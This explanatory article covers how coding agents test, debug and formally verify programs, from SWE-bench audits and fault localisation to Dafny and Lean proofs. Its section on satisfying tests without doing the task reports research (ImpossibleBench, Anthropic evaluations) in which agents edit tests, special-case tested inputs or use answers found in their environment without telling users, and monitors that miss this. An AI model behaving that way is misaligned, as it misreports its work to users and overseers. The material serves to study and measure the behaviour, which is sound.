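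Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. If about half of the runs succeed, the standard error of a score from 80 runs is between five and six percentage points, and with 30 conditions a few will score high by luck. The instruction "Make no mistakes" scored higher than giving no instruction, although he found no difference in what the agents did.

What the agents did in the 160 runs per condition is more informative than the scores:

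| Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Most agents sent in random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. Ten runs generated well-formed random inputs, and five of those found real bugs. |
| QuickCheck, a property-based library | In 63 runs the agent checked only one property. |
| Differential testing | In 135 runs the agent tried something like it, but none wrote two full implementations. Agents often wrote the same code twice, with the same bug. |
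| Test-driven development | Agents wrote twice as many tests, but they were more likely to miss the hard cases. |
| Verus, which can prove facts about Rust code | Agents proved abstract statements instead of checking their code. Some proofs only derived an assumption from itself. |
| Kani, which checks Rust code against stated conditions | Use was mostly superficial. One run found a serious bug. |

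Many tests would pass even if the program had the bug they should have caught. The Zstd format stores some data in four separate streams, and agents tested this feature with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass. Parts of the format also have to be read backwards. One agent listed the reversed order as a risk and wrote a test for it, but its program passed with the order wrong because the test data was a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

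One calculation in the format adds two bytes and a constant:

```
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00     correct
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00     what many agents wrote
```

The `|` operator combines numbers bit by bit without carrying, so the two lines agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128. A test with any of the other 254 values and a correct expected result would have exposed the mistake. Some agents used an automatic solver to prove facts about this calculation but still wrote the wrong line, because the solver had checked a separate description and not the Rust code.

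Luu prefers random testing in his professional work. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes his time at a hardware company that ran random tests constantly and had almost no hand-written ones. His experiment used one model and mainly one task, although he got similar results on the email protocol IMAP with 40 runs per condition. It shows what agents do when someone only names a testing technique. In Luu's experience, agents write much better tests once a person sets up a sensible structure and corrects them a few times.

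### Hidden tests can be wrong too

An agent can't fit its program to tests it never sees, but the tests may still be unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details of the developers' own solution. One test file for the program pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working fix with any other name fails.
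- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features that the task didn't request. One task for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix for one Django issue from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced fixes in detail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

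The audit makes the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified look suspicious. The benchmark has 82 faulty tasks, 16 per cent of the total. Claude Opus 5 solved 97 per cent of the benchmark and failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated details from the style of the project. The auditors may also have called some tasks impossible that were only hard.

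SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation of the benchmark. Human reviewers found that for 9.4 per cent of all tasks the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, put this figure at 4.1 per cent.

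### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Tests also leave out much of what developers want from a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge patches by five models. Maintainers decide which changes are merged, or accepted into the project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed 265 model-written patches that had passed the hidden tests and 31 that had failed.

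Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of those. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 per cent becomes an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

Even on this scale, merge rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Many rejections were about code quality, for example because a patch ignored the project's conventions, and such a patch can still work correctly. Other rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the bug, and the tests had missed these faults.

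The result fits with an earlier METR study (2025), in which agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes. Unlike a human developer, the agents in both studies had no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR expects better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

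The maintainers in METR's study looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good patch. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are more likely. An unfair test can also reject a patch that is bad anyway.

### Satisfying the tests without doing the task

The function that stores three averages is an invented example, but models do comparable things. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this by using tests that no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For `average`, such a test might require the marks 70, 80 and 90 to give 81. They told the agents to follow the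 description over the tests and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on a version of the SWE-bench tasks with a single expected result changed, and 54 per cent of the time on a version that kept the original check and added a contradictory one. On contest problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. Models that did better on the original benchmarks generally took more shortcuts, although newer Claude models took fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

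The 54 per cent for contradictory tests is better evidence of deliberate shortcuts than the 76 per cent for tests with a single changed result. An agent that followed a single changed result wasn't necessarily being dishonest. It might have believed the test, because in ordinary work a test that disagrees with a description may show what the developers really want. That explanation doesn't work for contradictory tests, because no straightforward program can satisfy them.

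Later models still do this. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5 per cent of a different set of impossible coding problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had the lowest, or close to the lowest, rate of successful cheating in training among recent models. It also reports that the model sometimes uses answers it finds in its coding environment without telling the user, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

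Better instructions can reduce the problem a great deal. These rates are for impossible tasks, and in the ImpossibleBench rows the tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| The same instruction | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
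| The same option | o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
| Instruction against shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| The same instruction | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's problems | 37.5% | 20% |

The instruction that almost eliminated shortcuts on contest problems had a much smaller effect in whole projects. Giving the agent an acceptable way to give up worked better there, though it made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. A user who asks only for passing tests does not give the agent that option.

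Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only kept most of the feedback and stopped agents from editing them, but an agent could still write code that handled only the tested cases. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest, as Gehring and colleagues did when they trained models on contest problems. The table of three averages would pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones.

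Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models search records of finished sessions for shortcuts. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of them on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, an agent had to make Django prefer the new names of two database settings, but a faulty test required the old ones. The agent followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation.

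## Finding the cause of a failure

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but it rarely shows what. For example, the negative result from the overflow in `average` does not point to the line that declares `sum` as a 32-bit integer. Debugging therefore involves finding the cause of a failure, which is called fault localisation, and then changing the code to remove that cause.

On *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash most often failed by writing a wrong fix, and next most often by making the fix in the wrong place.

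### Removing the cause or hiding the symptom

Making `average` return the absolute value of its result would remove the minus sign, but 147,483,648 is still the wrong average for two marks of 2,000,000,000. That patch plainly hides a symptom, but it is harder to judge whether a patch that catches an exception does the same.

Suppose a Python program reads one mark per line from a file and crashes with a `ValueError` because the file ends with a blank line. An agent changes the loop to this:

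```python
marks = []
for line in open("marks.txt"):
    try:
        marks.append(int(line))
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The program no longer crashes, and the average is right. But suppose someone types the last of the marks 70, 80 and 90 as `9O`, with a letter O. The program now averages only the first two marks and prints 75.0 without a warning, whereas the old one would have crashed and someone would have corrected the file.

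Whether this patch is a repair depends on the specification. If the program is supposed to skip every line that isn't a number, the patch is correct. If every mark must count, the agent should have skipped only blank lines and let the program crash on anything else. The code is identical in both cases, so looking for `except` and `pass` can't show whether the patch fixes the problem or hides it. Under the guidelines in *OmniCode*, code may handle errors the programmer expected but should not suppress unexpected ones.

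Both versions will pass a test that checks only that the program doesn't crash. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a system that has a model write such cover-ups to find out whether a test detects them. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids the agent to ignore exceptions, replace bad results with default values or add a special case for the failing example. It also tells the agent to work backwards from the symptom to the line where the program's state first becomes wrong.

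### Locating the fault

Programmers had automatic methods for this before language models. The best known, statistical fault localisation, compares the lines that passing and failing tests run. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, illustrate it with a function that should return the middle one of three numbers. A version of it begins like this:

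```python
def middle(x, y, z):
    if y < z:
        if x < y:
            return y
        elif x < z:
            return y      # should be x
```

Suppose the function passes five tests, (3, 3, 5), (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (5, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 4), and fails on (2, 1, 3), for which it returns 1. One common formula scores each line as

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that do.

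| Line | Failing tests that run it, of 1 | Passing tests that run it, of 5 | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

The formula correctly ranks line 6 highest, but the ranking doesn't show what is wrong there. The passing test (3, 3, 5) also runs line 6, and returning `y` gives the right result in that case because `x` and `y` are equal. The failure occurs only when `y` is smaller than `x`.

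Smytzek and colleagues built a tool that supplies this kind of explanation. It records which conditions hold, how values compare and which functions run in passing and failing tests. It then lists the differences in the order they occur and adds the list to the issue given to the agent. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, five agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 solved an average of 70.9 per cent with the list, compared with 48.5 per cent without it. With Qwen3.5, the average rose from 31.2 to 56.1 per cent. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers reduced the list to locations or shuffled it.

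These gains are larger than an ordinary user could expect, because the tool derived its explanations from the benchmark's hidden tests. The tests alone don't account for the gains, though, since RepairAgent, the agent that gained most, could already run them. The tool finds differences that correlate with the failure but does not prove that any of them causes it.

Current models hardly need help locating a fault in a short program. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put 610 single-line faults into solutions to programming problems. The solutions were typically about 13 lines long. Three models from 2026 identified the faulty statement 98.2 to 99.9 per cent of the time by reading the problem and the code, without running anything. They did almost as well when the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar. But the models were told that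 each program contained exactly one fault, and they had a precise description of what the program should do.

In whole projects, an agent can find the right file and still misunderstand the fault. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They picked out 12 tasks that none of the agents had solved, although the developers' fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found that file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten.

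One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and stores the original value separately. When a program saves the figure, matplotlib writes out the doubled value, so each save and load doubles it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers fixed this by saving the original value instead. Halving the value on loading would also seem to work on such a screen, but it would wrongly halve the resolution of every figure saved on an ordinary one.

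Mehtiyev and Assunção blame gaps in the agents' understanding of how the software fits together. Unfair hidden tests, like those in OpenAI's audit, may also explain some of the 12 failures. All 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, failed only 15 of the 500, so it must have solved at least 40 of those 55, perhaps partly from memory.

Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can look for its cause. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents find and fix bugs in web applications. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0 per cent of the tasks. The five agents that were given a detailed description of the bug, rather than having to find it, passed about 96 per cent.

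### Repairing a failed program or starting again

When a model's program fails a test, the model can repair it or write a new one. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for repair. The model writes a program, the harness runs it, and the model explains the code in words before trying again. Programmers call this kind of explanation rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining code line by line to a toy duck. Where tests were available, the method raised accuracy by up to 12 per cent.

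A repair costs about as much as another fresh attempt, however, and a fresh attempt might also succeed. Suppose a fresh sample (a new program, written without reference to earlier ones) succeeds with probability 0.3. Two independent samples then contain at least one success with probability

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

If the model instead repairs the first program whenever it fails, and the repair works with probability r, the total probability of success is 0.3 + 0.7r. This exceeds 0.51 only if r is greater than 0.3. So if a repair takes as much compute as a fresh sample, repairing is better only when it is more likely to produce a working program.

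Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with generating fresh ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave both methods the same number of programs and counted a success if any of them passed the tests. Repair often helped little or not at all. On a set of harder problems, GPT-4 did 5 per cent better with repair than with fresh samples alone when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, but 3 per cent worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Repair is presumably easier if at least one of the starting programs is nearly right, which is more likely with ten than with two.

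Diagnosis was GPT-4's weak point in repairing programs, and its repairs passed more often when people explained the faults. The researchers took 40 of GPT-4's failed programs and had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with them. When GPT-4 worked from its own explanations, 33.3 per cent of its repairs passed, compared with 52.6 per cent when it worked from the programmers'. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the programmers' 80.

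### When some problems are harder than others

The threshold of 0.3 applies when every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that a fresh sample has a 0.6 chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving any in the other half. The average is still 0.3. Out of 100 problems, the first round leaves 70 unsolved, made up of 20 from the easier half and all 50 of the hard ones. A second round of fresh samples solves 12 of the 20 and none of the 50, which brings the total solved to 42 instead of 51. Repair now has to fix only 12 of the 70 failures, about 17 per cent, to match resampling.

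That makes repair look better, but repairs also fail more often on hard problems. Olausson and colleagues found that repairing and starting again both succeed more often on easier problems, and they could not predict which would work better. Ideally, an agent would start again on the easier problems and repair the hard ones, but it usually doesn't know which are which.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with later models. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, allowed up to eight retries on basic Python exercises. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, allowed five attempts on HumanEval:

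| Study | Model | Fresh samples | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Arimbur | Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Small models do better by starting again than by repairing a failed program, while larger ones do about as well or slightly better with repair. Verma attributes the small models' results to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. This happened in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when the model didn't see the failed program. Verma also found that telling the models only that the program was wrong worked about as well as showing them the failed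 test.

Arimbur reports that repair also used fewer tokens than fresh sampling, but this seems to be mostly because of how the study counted. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the study apparently drew all five fresh samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and fresh samples used 231,000. By a rough calculation, fresh samples would have used about 66,000 if they had also stopped at the first program that passed.

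In the same study, some failures were harder to repair than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 22 problems at first and repaired 15 of them in one round, but only one more in the next three rounds. Across all the models, about 77 per cent of failures caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, were repaired, compared with about 45 per cent of wrong outputs.

Each of these problems requires only a single function, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. A large project is different because a fresh attempt means reading the code again, which may take a million tokens, while another edit takes few. If a fresh attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a repair uses a tenth as many tokens, ten independent repairs that each succeed only about 3.5 per cent of the time will do as well for the same number of tokens. Repeated repairs of one program aren't independent,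 but a low success rate for each can still be enough to match a fresh attempt.

### Giving agents a debugger

A debugger is a program that pauses another program while it runs, so that a person or an agent can inspect its variables and go on line by line. Python's is called pdb. In an example from Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, a script looks up the column `Price` in a table of Titanic passengers and crashes because there is no such column. The agent sends three commands:

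```
b 10            pause at line 10
c               run until then
p df.columns    print the names of the columns
```

The list contains a column named `prix`, the French word for price. The agent corrects the name and the script works.

debug-gym offers agents tools to view files, list folders, rewrite code, run the tests and use pdb. Yuan and colleagues tried it on 133 short exercises, ten small scripts with bugs that suit a debugger, and SWE-bench Lite. Each agent had up to 50 steps and ten rewrites. On the short exercises, pdb made no clear difference. These are some of the solve rates on SWE-bench Lite:

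| Model | No pdb | pdb from the start | pdb after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

The gains are less impressive than they look because the agents without pdb had no shell either. They couldn't write a small script to try something out, and every print statement they added used up one of their ten rewrites. Most coding agents have bash, so the table doesn't show how much a debugger would help them.

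*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) made a fairer comparison on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two agents had the same tools for searching, editing and testing, but one also had a shell and the other had pdb. With Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large open model, the shell agent solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks and the pdb agent solved 49.6 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 56.7 and 40.3 per cent. Giving the shell agent pdb as well did not improve its results.

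In any single pair of runs, the pdb agent solved some tasks that the shell agent missed, which could suggest that each tool suits different bugs. But two runs of the same agent also solve different tasks. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran each agent three times. For a task that the shell agent solved in a of its three runs and the pdb agent in b, they estimated the chance that one run of each would include a success as

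1 − (3 − a)(3 − b) / 9

Averaged over all tasks with Nemotron, one run with the shell and one with the debugger together reached 60.3 per cent, while two runs with the shell reached 62.7 per cent. Adding a second shell run therefore helped more than adding a debugger run.

The models' training may explain part of this, since they have probably seen far more shell commands than debugger sessions. Magnuson and colleagues cite another study in which training improved both the use of pdb and the results. Results also depend on how the agent accesses the debugger. *InspectCoder* (2025) describes a system that puts extra software between the model and pdb. The system repaired 67.9 per cent of faulty programs with the debugger and 58.9 per cent without it. According to Daxerer and colleagues, the rate fell to 25.7 per cent when the model used pdb directly.

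### Why print statements compete well

To find the overflow in `average`, an agent can add one line after the addition, inside the loop:

```c
printf("%d %d\n", i, sum);
```

With the two large marks, and braces around the loop body, the program prints:

```
0 2000000000
1 -294967296
```

The fault is at the second addition, where the sum first goes wrong. One edit and one run gave the agent every value of `sum`. With a debugger, it would normally set a breakpoint, then repeatedly continue and print the value. If each command takes a separate turn, the model also has to process the growing history each time.

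Agents seem to choose this approach when they can. Daxerer and colleagues let their three models run small scripts or use a debugger on the rewritten programs, but the models used the debugger in only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of runs. OpenAI's Luna 6 found 96.7 per cent of the faults with no tools, using an average of 2,000 tokens. With optional tools, it found 98.2 per cent and used an average of 3,300 tokens. When its instructions encouraged it to use the tools, it found 98.8 per cent and used an average of 55,000 tokens.

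Print statements work less well if the agent doesn't know beforehand which values matter, or if the failure appears only after an hour of running, because every new question requires another run. With a debugger, the agent can answer several questions during one pause. SWE-bench probably contains few such failures, as Magnuson and colleagues acknowledge, so their result may not apply to these cases.

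### Halving the search

Reading values is little help when there are many places to look. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes this problem in a project where 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler and tried to build the Linux kernel with it. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as a compiler known to be good. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Because the files were chosen at random, different agents could work on different bugs.

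The most efficient way to narrow down a single fault is to halve the number of suspects each time. Suppose the new compiler gets exactly one of 1,000 files wrong. The harness compiles 500 of them with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel breaks, the fault is among those 500, and otherwise it is among the other 500. The number of suspects falls like this:

1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

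If one of 1,000 files causes a failure, halving the set of suspect files each round finds it in at most ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Testing the files one at a time would take about 500 rounds on average. With a million files, halving would take at most 20 rounds.

The search finds the kernel file that exposes the bug. The bug is in the new compiler, so an agent still has to work out which part of the compiler mishandles that file.

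Programmers use the same method to find which change to a project introduced a bug. The command `git bisect` picks a version halfway between one that worked and one that doesn't. Usually a person or a test then judges whether that version is good or bad, and the search repeats in the half that remains. In *Time Travel* (2025), a language model makes this judgement by reading the changed code, which could help if no test exists. But a wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, ten in a row are all right only about 60 per cent of the time.

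### When two files fail only together

Halving stops working when a failure needs two files at once, because both halves pass if the two files are in different halves. Carlini's agents ran into this near the end of their work, when some pairs of files worked separately with the new compiler but failed together.

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced, can handle this. It tests smaller pieces, and also tests what remains when it leaves a piece out. Whenever a smaller set still fails, it continues with that set. Suppose there are eight files, and the kernel breaks only if the new compiler builds both file 3 and file 6. Without the tests that add nothing new, the search goes like this:

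| Files built with the new compiler | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | Works both times | Neither half is enough, so use smaller pieces |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, one pair at a time | Works each time | No pair is enough, so leave out one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | Fails | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | Works | Something in 5–6 is needed |
| 3–6 | Fails | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Fails | Drop 4 |
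| 3, 6 | Fails | Drop 5 |
| 3, then 6 | Works both times | Both are needed, so stop |

When the method finishes, removing any one of the remaining files makes the failure disappear. A different, smaller failing set may still exist, because the method doesn't try every combination. The failure must also recur reliably, because tests of a kernel that breaks only occasionally would give misleading results.

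Programmers have also applied the method to web pages, command-line options, code changes and configurations, according to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026). Once an agent knows which kernel file the new compiler gets wrong, it can use the same method to cut that file down to a few lines that still trigger the bug. Removing arbitrary pieces often leaves a file that no longer parses, so later versions of the method follow the structure of the input. Adapting these versions to each new format takes expert work. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) instead has a language model write the program that shortens the input, then gives the shortened input to the model that repairs the bug.

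## Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification can rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried, whereas debugging starts after a program has failed on some input. Verification needs a specification in formal logic, a program, and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification.

### A proof about the highest mark

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. This Dafny method finds the highest mark in an array:

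```dafny
method Highest(marks: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires marks.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < marks.Length ==> marks[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < marks.Length && marks[k] == m
{
  m := marks[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < marks.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= marks.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> marks[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && marks[k] == m
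  {
    if marks[i] > m { m := marks[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the allowed inputs. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. Here they require that no mark is higher than `m` (`==>` means "implies") and that `m` is one of the marks.

Dafny can't check this by running the loop, since there are infinitely many arrays. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program is about to test the loop condition. Together, the three `invariant` lines state that `m` is the highest of the first `i` marks. Dafny has to establish three facts:

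1. The invariant holds before the first round. At that point `i` is 1 and `m` is the first mark.
2. If the invariant holds before a round, it also holds after it. The round compares `m` with one more mark, keeps the higher of the two and adds one to `i`.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postconditions. By then `i` equals the length of the array, so the highest of the first `i` marks is the highest of all.

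Dafny turns these facts into logical formulas and sends them to an SMT solver, a program that can decide many such formulas automatically. Dafny also checks that the loop ends and that no access falls outside the array. It reports no errors for this method.

Suppose the method started with `m := 0` and `i := 0` instead. It would pass any test with ordinary marks and fail only on arrays in which every number is negative. Dafny would reject it no matter which invariants it had, because the second postcondition is false for those arrays. But Dafny also rejects the correct method if someone deletes the last two invariants, because the remaining ones are not enough to prove the postconditions. A rejection can therefore mean a faulty program, a faulty specification or an incomplete proof.

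Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof establishes that

for every input x, precondition(x) implies postcondition(x, program(x))

The precondition excludes the empty array, which crashed `average`. Wherever a Dafny program calls `Highest`, Dafny requires a proof that the array has at least one element.

Verus offers similar checks for Rust. In Lean, the proof is usually a separate text made of steps called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle work in much the same way.

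### Why an empty list counts as sorted

A specification for sorting seems easy to write: every element of the output must be at most as large as the ones after it.

```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i] <= out[j]
```

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, since the program can return 0, 0, 0 for the marks 70, 80 and 90. Requiring it to contain the same values is still too weak. For 3, 3, 5 it would allow 3, 5, 5. The missing clause is that each value must occur as often in the output as in the input:

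```dafny
ensures multiset(out) == multiset(marks)
```

This clause makes the proof longer, because the invariants must now rule out any step that loses or duplicates a value. Even with the clause, a program that sorts students by mark may put two students with equal marks in either order. The specification also sets no time limit, so a program could meet it by trying every possible ordering until it found a sorted one, and 20 marks have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

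Weak specifications also turn up in published collections. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of tasks that models had solved. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from other languages. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one with a valid proof.

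### What the proof takes for granted

Ten agents wrote and proved a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, named lean-zip. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives its main theorem. For any data smaller than one gibibyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this equation, so it doesn't show that the program compresses anything. It also covers only data that the program itself has compressed, not damaged or malicious files. A tester later used a fuzzer and Claude to attack lean-zip and found two bugs. According to the report quoted by jmason.ie (2026), one let an attacker make the program unusable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

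*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar gaps in a much larger project. Agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that has a prover, and the prover accepted all 49,280 facts it had to check. For most modules, those facts only ruled out run-time errors such as overflow and access outside an array. In the module for SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The proofs still passed because no specification mentioned the order of the fields. The first exchange of messages also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

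The proofs do not cover timing either, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long a calculation takes. Philipp's agents tested for such leaks with separate tools. The proofs apply to the Ada source code, but nobody has verified the compiler that turns it into machine code.

### Scores by language and by year

Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and a model has to write both a program and a proof for each. They call this vericoding. In September 2025, nine models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's errors after each:

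| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The success rates in the paper's abstract come from the last column, so no single model reached them. Dafny's integers have no maximum value, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers and need proofs that nothing overflows. Lean also requires the programmer to write more of the proof. After every step, a person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved, but these models saw this only a few times per task.

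Lean's low score is out of date. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a harness named EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5, without training the model further. An agent can pass a lemma (a smaller fact that a proof needs) to another agent with its own copy of the project, and that agent can do the same. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. By October 2026 the results were:

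| Benchmark | Lean tasks | An earlier score | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, hand-picked programming tasks | 189 | 4.9% (2025) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms | 77 | 62.3% (2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC, facts needed by real verification projects | 600 | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% |
| CLEVER, based on HumanEval | 161 | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% of the 143 that still work in current Lean |

EasyProver's figures also include tasks where the agent gave a machine-checked proof that the statement was false, as it did for nine NTP4VC tasks. Each statement was already written, so the agent only had to prove or refute it.

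CLEVER's full task is harder. A model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a reference written by people. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports 59 completed with newer agents. It also found errors in 80 of the references, so the score could hardly go higher, because a model that understood the description correctly would usually fail those tasks. Where the given material was sound, the agents succeeded up to 96.2 per cent of the time.

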